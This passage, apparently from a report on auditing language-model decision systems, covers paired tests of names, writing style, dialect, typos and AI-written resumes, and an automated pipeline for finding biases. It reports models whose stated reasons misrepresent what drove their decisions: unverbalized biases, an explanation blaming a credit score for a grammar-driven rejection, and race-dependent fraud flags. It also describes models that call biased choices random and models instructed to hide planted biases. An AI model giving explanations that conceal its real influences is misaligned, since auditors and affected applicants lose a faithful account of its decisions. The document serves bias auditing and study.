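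Removing three required qualifications rarely changes Nemotron's yes-or-no shortlisting decision, so an unchanged decision after a surname change is weak evidence that the model ignores surnames. Removing the qualifications is a positive control because it should change the decision, and the yes-or-no question mostly fails this check. An auditor should test the form of answer that the employer uses, and also ask for a numerical score, which can show differences that the yes-or-no answer hides.

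### Device, email address and signature

An application may include details such as the applicant's phone type, email provider or a line like "Sent from my iPhone". The experiments on order and names did not vary these details, so they cannot show how much a language model relies on them. The German retailer's data showed that phone type predicts default, but not whether a language model given the phone type would act on it.

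Lukassen and colleagues added notes, such as a statement that one assistant was female, to comparisons of AI answers. In the typical decision model, these notes changed 3 choices in 100 beyond chance. A neutral note that the assistant was a software engineer changed 4. Most of the effect came from adding any note, so a test of signatures should compare two similar signatures rather than a signature and a blank space.

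The following test would measure all three details in a lending system:

1. Take real applications, including many borderline ones, and remove any existing device details, email addresses and signatures.
2. For the device, add "Device: iPhone" to one version and "Device: Android phone" to the other.
3. For the email address, use the same neutral name before the @ sign and change only the provider. A full name or a birth year in the address would introduce another detail.
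4. For the signature, end one version with "Sent from my iPhone" and the other with "Sent from my Android phone."
5. Run each comparison separately, with the applicant's income stated in every version.
6. Add a harmless change of the same size as a baseline, such as "Sent from my phone" and "Sent from my mobile." As a positive control, change the applicant's income.

If the iPhone version still does better when both versions give the same income, the model is not just using the phone as a proxy for income. The auditor can also repeat the test without giving the income. If the iPhone version does better only in that test, this suggests that the model infers wealth from the phone.

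With three comparisons, the significance threshold is $0.05 / 3$, or about 0.017. With a flip rate of 6%, detecting a net shift of two percentage points with 80% power takes about 1,600 applications. If the detail has no effect, the corrected interval will extend about 1.5 points to either side of the estimate, usually narrow enough to rule out a shift of two points.

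## Testing writing style

Writing style is harder to test than file order or names. Changing the style of a letter means rewriting nearly every sentence, which can alter a fact and is likely to change some decisions whatever the new style is. Priest's audit of systems that decide consumer complaints controls for both problems.

### Thirty-six versions of each complaint

Priest used complaints from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Three systems chose an outcome for each complaint: no action, an action without payment such as correcting the customer's data, or a monetary remedy. Two of the systems were ordinary language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the third was the typed decision model Jev.

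GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini independently rewrote each complaint in the styles of 36 imagined people, with instructions to change the vocabulary, sentence structure and tone but not the facts. These personas cover every combination of two ages, two levels of education, three levels of socioeconomic status and three places to live (urban, suburban and rural). Jev judged both sets of rewrites, while each GPT model judged only its own.

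Priest explored the method on 2,000 complaints, then fixed the main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, rewritten as 72,000 texts. Testing once on held-out data prevents a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking. The flip rates and the breakdown of variation described below lack this protection because Priest added them after seeing the main results.

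The audit has several controls. Jev scored 1,000 unchanged texts a second time to measure noise, and judged every text with the three outcomes listed in all six orders. The two rewrites of each persona give a paraphrase baseline for Jev, since they differ in wording but imitate the same kind of person. The GPT models have no such baseline because neither judged the other's rewrites. For the positive controls, a model edited 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss or making the problem the customer's fault.

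All three systems responded strongly to the positive controls. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the edit strengthened the complaint than when it weakened it. This effect is far larger than the effects of style, so the audit relies on its large sample to detect small gaps.

### Group gaps and individual decisions

Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-status style received slightly more generous remedies. Whether the persona lived in a city or the country made no detectable difference. On the held-out complaints, the rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by less than 0.5 percentage points in every comparison. The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate was 0.47 points higher (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83) for complaints in a college-educated style.

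Priest also combined the held-out complaints with the 2,000 exploratory ones. In the combined set, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high-status and low-status writing in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, and the interval extended to 1.11 points. Monetary remedies are rare, so even this small gap means that complaints in low-status writing received about 8% fewer of them.

Individual decisions were less stable than the small gaps suggest. In the next table, the flip rate is the chance that two style versions of one complaint receive different decisions about money. Jev appears twice because it judged both sets of rewrites. For each set, its cutoff was chosen so that it awarded money as often as the GPT model that wrote the rewrites.

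| System | Versions awarded money | Flip rate | Awards lost in another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If an auditor picks two versions at random, half of the flips on average are cases in which only the first version wins money. The chance that a complaint loses its award in another style is therefore

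$$\frac{\text{flip rate}/2}{\text{share awarded money}}$$

For GPT-4o-mini, this is 1.9 divided by 8.6, so 22% of the versions that won money would have won none in a different style. The flip rate is only 3.8% because most complaints win no money in any style.

Some of these flips are noise, since GPT-4o-mini's choices varied slightly even on identical complaints. GPT-5-mini's higher flip rate probably comes from how it decides rather than from more disruptive rewrites, because Jev was more consistent on GPT-5-mini's rewrites than on GPT-4o-mini's.

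Comparing only the most probable outcomes also misses some changes in probability. Jev's most probable outcome was the same across all 36 of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites for 63% of complaints, and across all 36 of GPT-5-mini's for 74%. In about a quarter of the complaints where it stayed the same, the probability of a monetary remedy still varied by more than 10 percentage points.

### How much of the variation comes from the persona

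The flip rates alone do not show whether the systems respond to the persona or to any change of wording. Priest examined this for Jev with total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities and halves the result:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

If the probability of "no action" falls from 70% to 65% and the probability of a monetary remedy rises from 5% to 10%, the distance is 0.05. These were Jev's averages:

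| Texts compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| The same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| The same text, with the outcomes in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two rewrites for the same persona | 0.091 |
| Two rewrites for different personas | 0.092 |

Changing the persona affected Jev's answer barely more than rewording the complaint for the same persona did. A comparison with repeat runs alone would have made the difference between personas look more than four times as large as the noise.

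This comparison has a weakness. The two rewrites come from different models, and a large difference between the models could hide a small persona effect. Priest therefore also divided the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy, across all versions of a complaint, into its sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appear in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
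| Which model wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| Effects found only in one model's rewrite for one persona | 39% |
| Order of the outcomes, and noise | 12% |

Nearly all of the 1.6% comes from persona effects that vary by complaint. For example, a formal style might help in a dispute about a fee and hurt in one about a closed account. Effects that were the same for every complaint account for only 0.04%. They still appear as gaps between groups because averaging over thousands of texts cancels most of the other variation.

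The true share of persona effects could be higher than 1.6%, because the 39% could include persona effects that appear in only one model's rewrites. The 39% is probably mostly chance differences in wording, but the design cannot separate the two. The breakdown covers only Jev, for which most of the instability is arbitrariness and a small amount is profiling.

### Delivery, structure and content

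To find out which features of the writing produced the group gaps, Priest had Jev rate every rewrite on 19 features from the three families the audit fixed in advance. The personas strongly affected delivery, accounting for 73% of the variation in vocabulary among versions of the same complaint, 71% in formality, 58% in grammar and 37% in politeness. They also affected structure, explaining 26% of the variation in how clearly the events were ordered. They explained at most 2.3% of the variation in any content feature, as expected if the rewrites kept the facts.

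A regression then measured how much adjusting for the features reduced each gap, and divided that reduction among the three families. The gaps are measured in steps on the three-outcome scale, where one step separates no action from a non-monetary action.

| GPT-4o-mini's gap | Size | Delivery | Structure | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College over high school | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
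| High over low status | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Delivery accounts for roughly four to seven times as much of each gap as content does. But structure, which Priest treats as relevant only to procedure, accounts for about a third of each gap. An auditor who treated structure as fully legitimate would find a smaller unfair effect from the same data.

The regression shows association, not cause. It also can't separate grammar from formality, because the features tend to occur together. Jev's ratings may be wrong in ways related to the persona.

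When Priest asked GPT-4o-mini to guess who had written the texts, it labeled 96% of the versions "young" and 92% "college," yet its decisions varied with the style. A model may treat a group differently even when it cannot name the writer's group, so auditors could miss the difference if they only ask the model to guess who wrote a text.

### Rewrites that changed facts

A flip is not a fault if the rewrite changed something that matters. To check for this, Priest had two models that were not being audited, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare the originals with GPT-4o-mini's rewrites without seeing the decisions. Each model flagged at least 98% of the deliberate edits from the positive controls.

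Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the persona rewrites as containing a change that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. At least one model flagged 13.2%, and both flagged 1.8%. They agreed on whether to flag a rewrite only slightly more often than chance, so the true rate is uncertain. Many of the flagged changes concerned amounts, responsibility or how certain the customer sounded. Changes in certainty are hard to judge because adding "I think" to "the bank made an error" makes the style more hesitant and also weakens the claim.

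Priest then removed every rewrite that either model had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on the audited complaints fell from 5.0% to 4.7%, so changed facts explain little of its instability. Jev's rate fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but this part of the audit covered only 40 complaints, so the true reduction could be much larger.

Another limit is that a model asked to write like a low-status person with a high school education produces a stereotype, so real customers' letters could have larger or smaller effects. The audit did not vary dialect, race, gender or whether the writer was a native speaker of English. It also used only one prompt, which told the systems that only about 3% of complaints lead to a monetary remedy. Nobody knows which outcome each complaint deserved, so the audit can show that the systems' decisions were inconsistent but not which decisions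 were wrong.

### Patients describing the same illness

Medical exam questions have known answers, so they can show whether a change in style makes a model answer incorrectly. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices, one clinical, one that mentioned money and work, and one that used family, tradition and bodily metaphors. A separate check confirmed that each retelling contained the original facts. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions.

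Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the patient voice about money and work, and 53.1% for the cultural patient voice. The patient voices led to about 26% more wrong answers than the clinical one. All twelve models did worse with both patient voices, and the drop was no smaller for the larger models.

One case concerned a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia. The clinical version stated that the patient had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the cultural version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia. That disease typically causes visual hallucinations, so the models apparently mistook the denial for a symptom.

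This effect is much larger than the group gaps in Priest's audit, but the retellings changed more than style. The patients' versions averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical ones. Most added a medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, and about half did not give the patient's age as a number. The researchers also generated the patients' versions at a higher temperature.

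Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences. The average penalty was about the same for shorter and longer retellings, and for cases with few added details. In the 106 cases where both patient versions gave the age and neither added more than one relevant detail, the penalty was still 6.5 points (95% interval 2.6 to 10.5). It was also still 6.8 points in the 84 cases where the model had accidentally copied the entire original text after the story about money and work.

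The missing age therefore explains only a small part of the penalty. The most likely remaining causes are the voice and the extra material around the facts. The researchers do not claim to have separated the effect of voice from that of the generation settings.

The study has one retelling per voice and no paraphrase baseline. A second clinical retelling, as long as the patients' versions and generated at the same temperature, would show how much accuracy falls without a change of voice. This baseline matters less for accuracy than for a flip rate, because harmless rewording should correct some answers as well as introduce errors. It would still be useful, because long, loosely written text may lower accuracy whoever the narrator is.

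Singh and colleagues also cite *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), in which Gourabathina and colleagues found that typos and informal or colorful language changed models' medical recommendations. That result also needs to be compared with the effect of harmless rewording, because when Yang and colleagues reanalyzed the related MedPerturb data, only colorful language had a larger effect than paraphrasing.

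### Users' own words and dialect

Tests with rewritten text depend on a model's imitation of how people write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) instead used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The people had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. The researchers put the same questions after each conversation, such as whether a symptom requires seeing a doctor, and compared the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to different groups.

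In some areas, the answers for Black and white users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. When asked whether to see a doctor, both models tended to answer yes more often for most non-white groups than for white users. They suggested lower starting salaries to non-white users, but the largest average gap was just over $400.

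The study has no paraphrase baseline. It uses many different conversations from each group, which makes it less likely to mistake the effect of a single phrase for a group difference. However, the groups may also discuss different subjects. If older users ask about their health more often, the subject of the earlier conversation could change the medical answers even if style had no effect. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, so there would probably be fewer differences on ordinary questions.

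The share of questions with significant differences includes shifts in either direction. The researchers therefore tested separately whether the shifts had a consistent direction across all the questions in an area, because a consistent direction is the evidence of profiling.

Researchers have studied dialect for longer. Kearney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models sentenced a criminal defendant more severely when his social media posts were in African American English than in standard American English. In another experiment, models recommended places to live and universities, and their recommendations did not differ significantly between the dialects. The effect of a dialect therefore seems to depend on the decision, so an auditor should test it in the task the system performs. Results for Black-sounding names are a poor substitute, since Tonneau and colleagues found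 that names and dialect often changed different answers.

### Typing errors

Typing errors are easier to control than style because a program can insert them at a chosen rate. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested typed decision models on short requests that they had to sort by intent. The program replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, deleted or doubled a letter, or swapped two letters. These are the accuracies for Jev and for Laya, an openly available model, with errors in 10% of the words:

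| Model | Language | Clean text | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Laya, trained further on this task | English | 97.3% | 94.9% |
| Laya, trained further on this task | Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 75.2% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% |

On clean English text, the further-trained Laya was 1.2 points more accurate than Jev. With typing errors, the advantage shrank to 0.2 points. An organization that chose between them using clean test data might pick a model whose advantage mostly disappears on its customers' real messages.

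Brom also tested a common safeguard, in which the system decides alone only when its confidence is above a threshold chosen so that 95% of those decisions are right. A threshold chosen on clean text often failed on text with errors, even for Jev. A loss of one or two points was enough to bring Jev's accuracy on the decisions it made alone below 95%.

The study compares each noisy text with its clean original and has no paraphrase baseline, although some of its other changes serve nearly as well as one. Swapping neighboring words or dropping punctuation had almost no effect, so the models were responding to damaged words rather than to untidiness in general. The fall in accuracy understates the flip rate, because noise in the text sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

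These requests did not involve decisions about people. The same test on a complaints system would show whether it sends messages to the wrong department more often when customers make more typos, perhaps because they are dyslexic or writing on a phone.

### Resumes written by a language model

In Priest's audit, the choice of model used to rewrite a complaint affected Jev far more than the persona the model was imitating. Many job applicants now have a language model write or polish their resumes, so an auditor should also test whether a screening system favors text written by AI.

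For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written resumes from before AI writing tools were common. They removed the summary at the top of each resume and had a model write a new one from the rest. They then gave the same model both summaries in random order and had it choose the stronger one. They limited the length of the new summaries because models often choose longer text.

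Their measure of bias is the share of comparisons in which the model picks its own summary, minus the share in which it picks the human one. If $s$ is the share it gives to its own, then

$$\text{bias} = s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1$$

After adjusting for quality, GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which means it would choose its own summary in 91 of 100 comparisons between texts of equal measured quality. The adjusted bias was between 67% and 82% for the larger models, 28% for Mistral 7B, 11.6% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and not significant for a Llama model with 1 billion.

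Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each entered twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the screening model, and the model filled four interview slots. They report that the versions with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to get a slot. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

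### Better writing or the model's own manner

A model could choose its own summaries because they are better. Only some of the human summaries were polished, and the shortest was three words long. The model had also read the whole resume, so it could include achievements that the applicant had left out of the summary. Since the judge saw only the two summaries, it might reasonably have preferred the one with more evidence of skill.

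Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting statistically for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the resume. These features measure quality only indirectly, so a summary can match another on all of them and still be less persuasive. They also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. The models often chose their own summaries even when the readers preferred the applicant's. This comparison is better evidence, but only three readers assessed each combination of writers, and each reader judged only 30 pairs.

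A further experiment addressed the added content by having the models revise the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one, with instructions to preserve the person's experience and qualifications. Most models still preferred their own versions, though less strongly. This makes added achievements a less likely explanation for the preference, but the revised summaries may still be better written than the originals.

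These results support a preference for AI text over human text. Whether a model prefers its *own* text is a separate question, and comparisons between models are more informative. If models reward good writing, different judges should favor the same writer. If they reward their own manner, each judge should favor itself. The table gives the raw results, before any adjustment for quality:

| Writers compared | Judge | Favored writer | Bias |
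|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 45% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | 1.6% |

GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and by a wider margin than DeepSeek did, which is hard to explain as a preference for one's own style. All three judges favored DeepSeek whenever it was one of the writers, which suggests that they agreed its summaries were the best. Llama's nearly even choices could mean that it only weakly prefers its own text, or that it is a less discerning judge.

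After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek still favored its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's, while the other two showed no consistent preference for their own. When human readers' choices were used to measure quality, none of the three significantly favored its own summaries over another model's. The interval for one comparison ran from −22% to 47%, so the test was too small to rule out a substantial bias.

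The evidence that models prefer AI text in general is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each model favors its own. A useful comparison would have each model choose between a human summary and another model's. If GPT-4o favored Llama's summaries over human ones as strongly as it favors its own, "self-preference" would be the wrong name for the effect.

The study also has no paraphrase baseline. An ordinary one would not be enough, because a model usually writes the paraphrases, so they would have its style too. An auditor could instead prepare four versions of each summary with the same facts: the original and versions polished by a human editor, the screening model, and another company's model. If all three polished versions gain about equally, the screening model is rewarding polish. If the two AI-polished versions gain more than the human-polished one, although human readers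 rate them equally, it favors AI text. If the version it polished itself gains most, and other companies' models do not share that preference, it favors its own style.

For most jobs, all three results would be a problem. A summary polished by software is poor evidence of how well the applicant writes, and the applicant cannot know which model an employer uses.

### Two recruitment platforms

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports tests of two commercial products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Two of the group's staff posed as applicants, one for a legal job and one for a technical job. For each job, the group posted ten identical listings and submitted the same CV to all ten.

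Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant got an interview, under the group's own rule of rejecting scores below 6 out of 10. Since nothing in the application had changed, these differences are noise in the scoring. Ten submissions of one CV are enough to show that the noise exists, but two applicants are too few to estimate how often it would change a decision.

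The platforms also scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the applicants' own, even though the ChatGPT versions omitted the names of employers and universities. This result is hard to interpret because the CVs differed both in who wrote them and in how closely they matched the job listing. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the applicants wrote bare lists of their education and work, while ChatGPT received the entire listing and was told to use information from it.

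Talenteria (2026) gave the same explanation in its reply to the group, noting that a CV tailored to a listing contains more matching terms. It also said it had since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4 generation models with the GPT-5 family and changed how it derives its scoring criteria, so the results may not describe the current product.

Talenteria's explanation is plausible, but the higher scores can still do harm, because repeating an employer's words is weak evidence that an applicant can do the job. To separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using a model to write the CV, a tester would need four CVs per applicant, all with the same facts: a plain and a tailored one written by a person, and a plain and a tailored one written by a model.

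Researchers who use a model to change a text's style need to check that the facts stayed the same. Personnel Today describes a test in which the recruitment agency Oriel Partners had ChatGPT improve 100 real CVs for a job at the agency. The new versions scored higher with a screening tool built on ChatGPT, but they contained an average of 14 false statements each, including invented skills and experience. Those statements could have raised the scores even if the change in style had no effect.

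## Finding influences that nobody thought to test

An auditor can run a paired test only on a detail that someone has thought of. A checklist of race, sex, age and file order will not reveal a preference for formal writing. Some influences are so odd that almost no checklist would include them. For example, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading model for scoring chatbot answers often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words.

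Testing every conceivable detail would take too much computation. With 1,000 details, a 6% flip rate and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a net shift of two percentage points takes about 3,600 pairs per detail, or 3.6 million pairs in total. Reading the model's chain of thought takes less, but it reveals only the influences mentioned there. Several research groups have therefore automated the search for details worth testing.

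### From thirty applications to a list of suspects

Arcuschin and colleagues built a pipeline that proposes details, which they call concepts, and then tests them. They tried it on three decisions: whether to interview someone for a software engineering job (1,336 resumes), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student (1,500 synthetic applications). The seven models they tested, all from 2025, were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4; OpenAI's GPT-4.1; xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast; and the Qwen team's QwQ-32B.

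The pipeline works as follows:

1. Group the inputs. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each group.
2. Propose concepts. OpenAI's o3 reads these thirty applications and lists details that might sway a biased human. It does not see the tested model's decisions. For each concept, it also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it.
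3. Edit each concept in and out. GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or reverses it.
4. Filter out confounded edits. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5 for how well they isolate the concept. The concept survives if at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5.
5. Check the ordinary reasoning. The tested model decides a sample of unedited applications, and GPT-5-mini reads its chain of thought. If more than 30% of the answers cite the concept as a reason, the pipeline drops it.
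6. Test in stages. The first stage uses 200 applications, and later stages add more. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, checks for a net shift.
7. Check the reasoning again, this time in the pairs whose decisions flipped. The pipeline drops a concept if the model cites it in more than 30% of them.
8. Stop early when the answer is clear, whether the concept has an effect or not.

Stopping early needs special care. An auditor who checks the results after every stage, and stops as soon as one looks significant, gets more false alarms than one who checks once. The pipeline therefore sets a much stricter threshold for the early stages:

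$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right)$$

Here $t_s$ is the share of the applications used by stage $s$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z$ is the value that gives the usual corrected threshold when $t_s = 1$. For example, 80 concepts entered testing for Gemma 3 27B in hiring, so the final threshold was $0.05/80$, or 0.000625. Halfway through the resumes, a concept would have needed a p-value below about 0.0000013.

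The pipeline also stops testing a concept if simulations put its chance of reaching significance below 1%. Together, the two stopping rules cut the cost of the study from about $7,500 to $5,000.

### The definition of an unverbalized bias

For an application $x$ and a concept $c$, let $x_c^+$ be the version that promotes the concept and $x_c^-$ the version that diminishes it. Let $M$ be 1 for a favorable decision and 0 for an unfavorable one. The flipped pairs then form two sets:

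$$D^+ = \{x : M(x_c^+) = 1,\ M(x_c^-) = 0\} \qquad D^- = \{x : M(x_c^+) = 0,\ M(x_c^-) = 1\}$$

The concept is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. First, $D^+$ and $D^-$ must differ significantly in size, which means a significant net shift. Second, the model must rarely cite the concept when the decision flips:

$$\frac{1}{|D^+ \cup D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^+ \cup D^-} V(c, x) \le 0.3$$

$V(c, x)$ is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the concept as a justification, and 0 otherwise. Repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as "not a factor" does.

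The first condition excludes arbitrariness. A detail that flipped 40% of decisions, equally often in each direction, would not qualify.

The 30% threshold is generous, since a model can cite a concept in one flip out of four and the bias still counts as unverbalized. The exact threshold matters less than it might seem, because models tend to cite a concept either often or hardly ever. Only 8% of the citation rates in flipped pairs fell between 20% and 40%. The detector, GPT-5-mini, is a larger source of error. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples, and when it disagreed, it usually reported a citation that they did not find.

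### Spanish, flawless English and formal tone

The pipeline detected shifts by gender, race and religion that a conventional audit might also have found, and three others that such an audit would probably have missed. The table gives the net shift in percentage points toward the version with the named quality. "Cited" means the model cited the concept too often for it to count.

| Model | Spanish fluency, hiring | English proficiency, loans | Formal tone, loans |
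|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Cited | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Cited | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cited | 2.1 | Not detected |
| GPT-4.1 | Cited | Not detected | Not detected |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Cited | Not detected | Not detected |
| QwQ-32B | 4.0 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cited | Not detected | Not detected |

One of the English pairs concerns Li Wei, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wants $3,064 for legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B approved the version written in flawless English and rejected the one with frequent grammatical errors. Its explanation for the rejection was that the credit score was "too low," although the score was the same in both versions. Its explanations mentioned the quality of the English in only 1% of such flips.

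The formal-tone result for Gemma 3 27B comes from 1,490 pairs. Judging from the p-value, roughly 97 decisions flipped toward the formal version and 32 toward the casual one. The study has no paraphrase baseline, so some of these flips may be due to ordinary sensitivity to rewording. But rewording alone would not normally produce a three-to-one split unless the formal versions also contained more favorable content.

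The Spanish result is harder to interpret. The job description did not ask for a second language, but some edits added work experience along with the language, such as translating technical documents. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested four languages on 200 resumes with four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points in every model. The effect ranged from −0.5 to 2.0 points for French, −2.5 to 1.0 for German, and 0 to 5.5 for Mandarin. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies. But none of these results passed the full test, and a model might also favor Spanish because it is more useful to an American employer.

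Another experiment suggests that almost any favorable addition may help a resume. The researchers generated three new sets of edits for nine hiring concepts and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. All 27 estimates favored the version with the concept. The estimates averaged 1.6 points for the four concepts that the pipeline had reported as biases, including Spanish, and 2.0 points for the five it had not reported, including willingness to relocate and skill with equipment. Researchers therefore need to compare Spanish fluency with another harmless skill of similar value, just as they need to compare a rewrite with a paraphrase baseline.

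### One sentence and two accounts of the same debt

Arcuschin and colleagues introduce the method with two loan applications from a man named Miguel Garcia that differ by one sentence about his religion. His finances are the same in both, including his debt-to-income ratio, the share of his income that goes to debt payments. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other. When it rejected him, it described the ratio as an obstacle that nothing else in the file could overcome, but when it approved him, it wrote that his creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. Neither answer mentions religion.

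Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. The p-value implies that about 225 decisions flipped in favor of the minority religion and 130 flipped the other way. Garcia's result could be due to chance, as with the vacation loan, but the overall shift almost certainly is not.

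A second pair shows that a model's reasoning can change without becoming false, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two answers. In both applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and flagged possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan.

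### Whether stated reasons reveal influences

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults in an explanation. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, while an unsound one cites something that did not. An unverbalized bias makes an explanation incomplete, even if every reason it gives also influenced the answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help predict what they will do in other cases. But it also describes a case where an explanation was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. The model reversed its prediction when the person's race and marital status changed but the occupation did not, so someone relying on the explanation would have predicted the wrong answer.

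Models can also misdescribe how they chose. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to pick an activity at random. When their choices favored the activity they preferred, they rarely disclosed this and usually described the choice as random, or as random as they could make it.

Training a model to reason at length does not seem to solve the problem of unmentioned influences. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model built on the same base. In its chain of thought on loan decisions, QwQ cited 96 of the 99 tested concepts that significantly shifted its decisions, and the conventional model cited 104 of 107. Many of these concepts were ordinary lending criteria. Each model rarely mentioned the other three.

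Instructions can also stop a model from mentioning an influence in its stated reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions as a Republican, its rate of agreement rose by 19 points, and it mentioned the role in 18% of the relevant answers. When they also told it to hide the role, it never mentioned the role, and agreement rose by 23 points. An auditor can use stated reasons to find possible influences, but a detail's absence from those reasons does not show that it had no effect.

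### When the model admits the influence

The pipeline is designed to find hidden influences, so it discards the ones that a model cites, including some of the largest. In hiring, flawless English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, over three times the largest shift among the reported biases. The pipeline discarded this result because the model cited English in 79% of its answers. Living near the job raised the rate by 20 points and was discarded for the same reason.

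An admitted influence can be improper. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in university admissions, but the first check of its reasoning had removed 69 of the 79 concepts before any test. Grok inferred one applicant's race from the name Shanice and wrote that it "adds diversity value," although it was never instructed to consider diversity. If a university may not weigh race, a decision that does so is unlawful even when the reason is stated.

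When a model states an influence openly, a reviewer can find it more easily by searching the model's reasoning, but the search does not measure how much the influence changes decisions. Grok cited perceived minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, and GPT-4.1 cited it in 6%. GPT-4.1's decisions shifted by 2.6 points toward applicants perceived as belonging to a minority. Arcuschin and colleagues say the bias operates identically in both models, but the filter removed the concept before the pipeline could measure Grok's shift.

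The method would also miss a false denial. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting," which counts as citing them under the formal definition. A model could therefore call religion irrelevant but still act on it, and the results would not show the influence.

Grok's openness only partly explains its short list. Of 30 concepts that the pipeline reported for at least one other model, it did not report 27 for Grok. Grok mentioned 10 of those 27, and the other 17 had no significant effect.

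An auditor who uses this pipeline should therefore also measure the cited concepts and judge whether each is relevant to the decision. The auditor can then use the citation check to identify which problems a reviewer could find by reading the model's answers.

### Planted biases and repeated runs

To test whether the pipeline could find a known bias, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor 20 concepts in loan decisions. In half of the 80 tests the model had to hide the bias, and in the other half it had to state it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), identified the direction of each correctly, and filtered out all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the detector mistook related words in the financial reasoning for citations of the concept.

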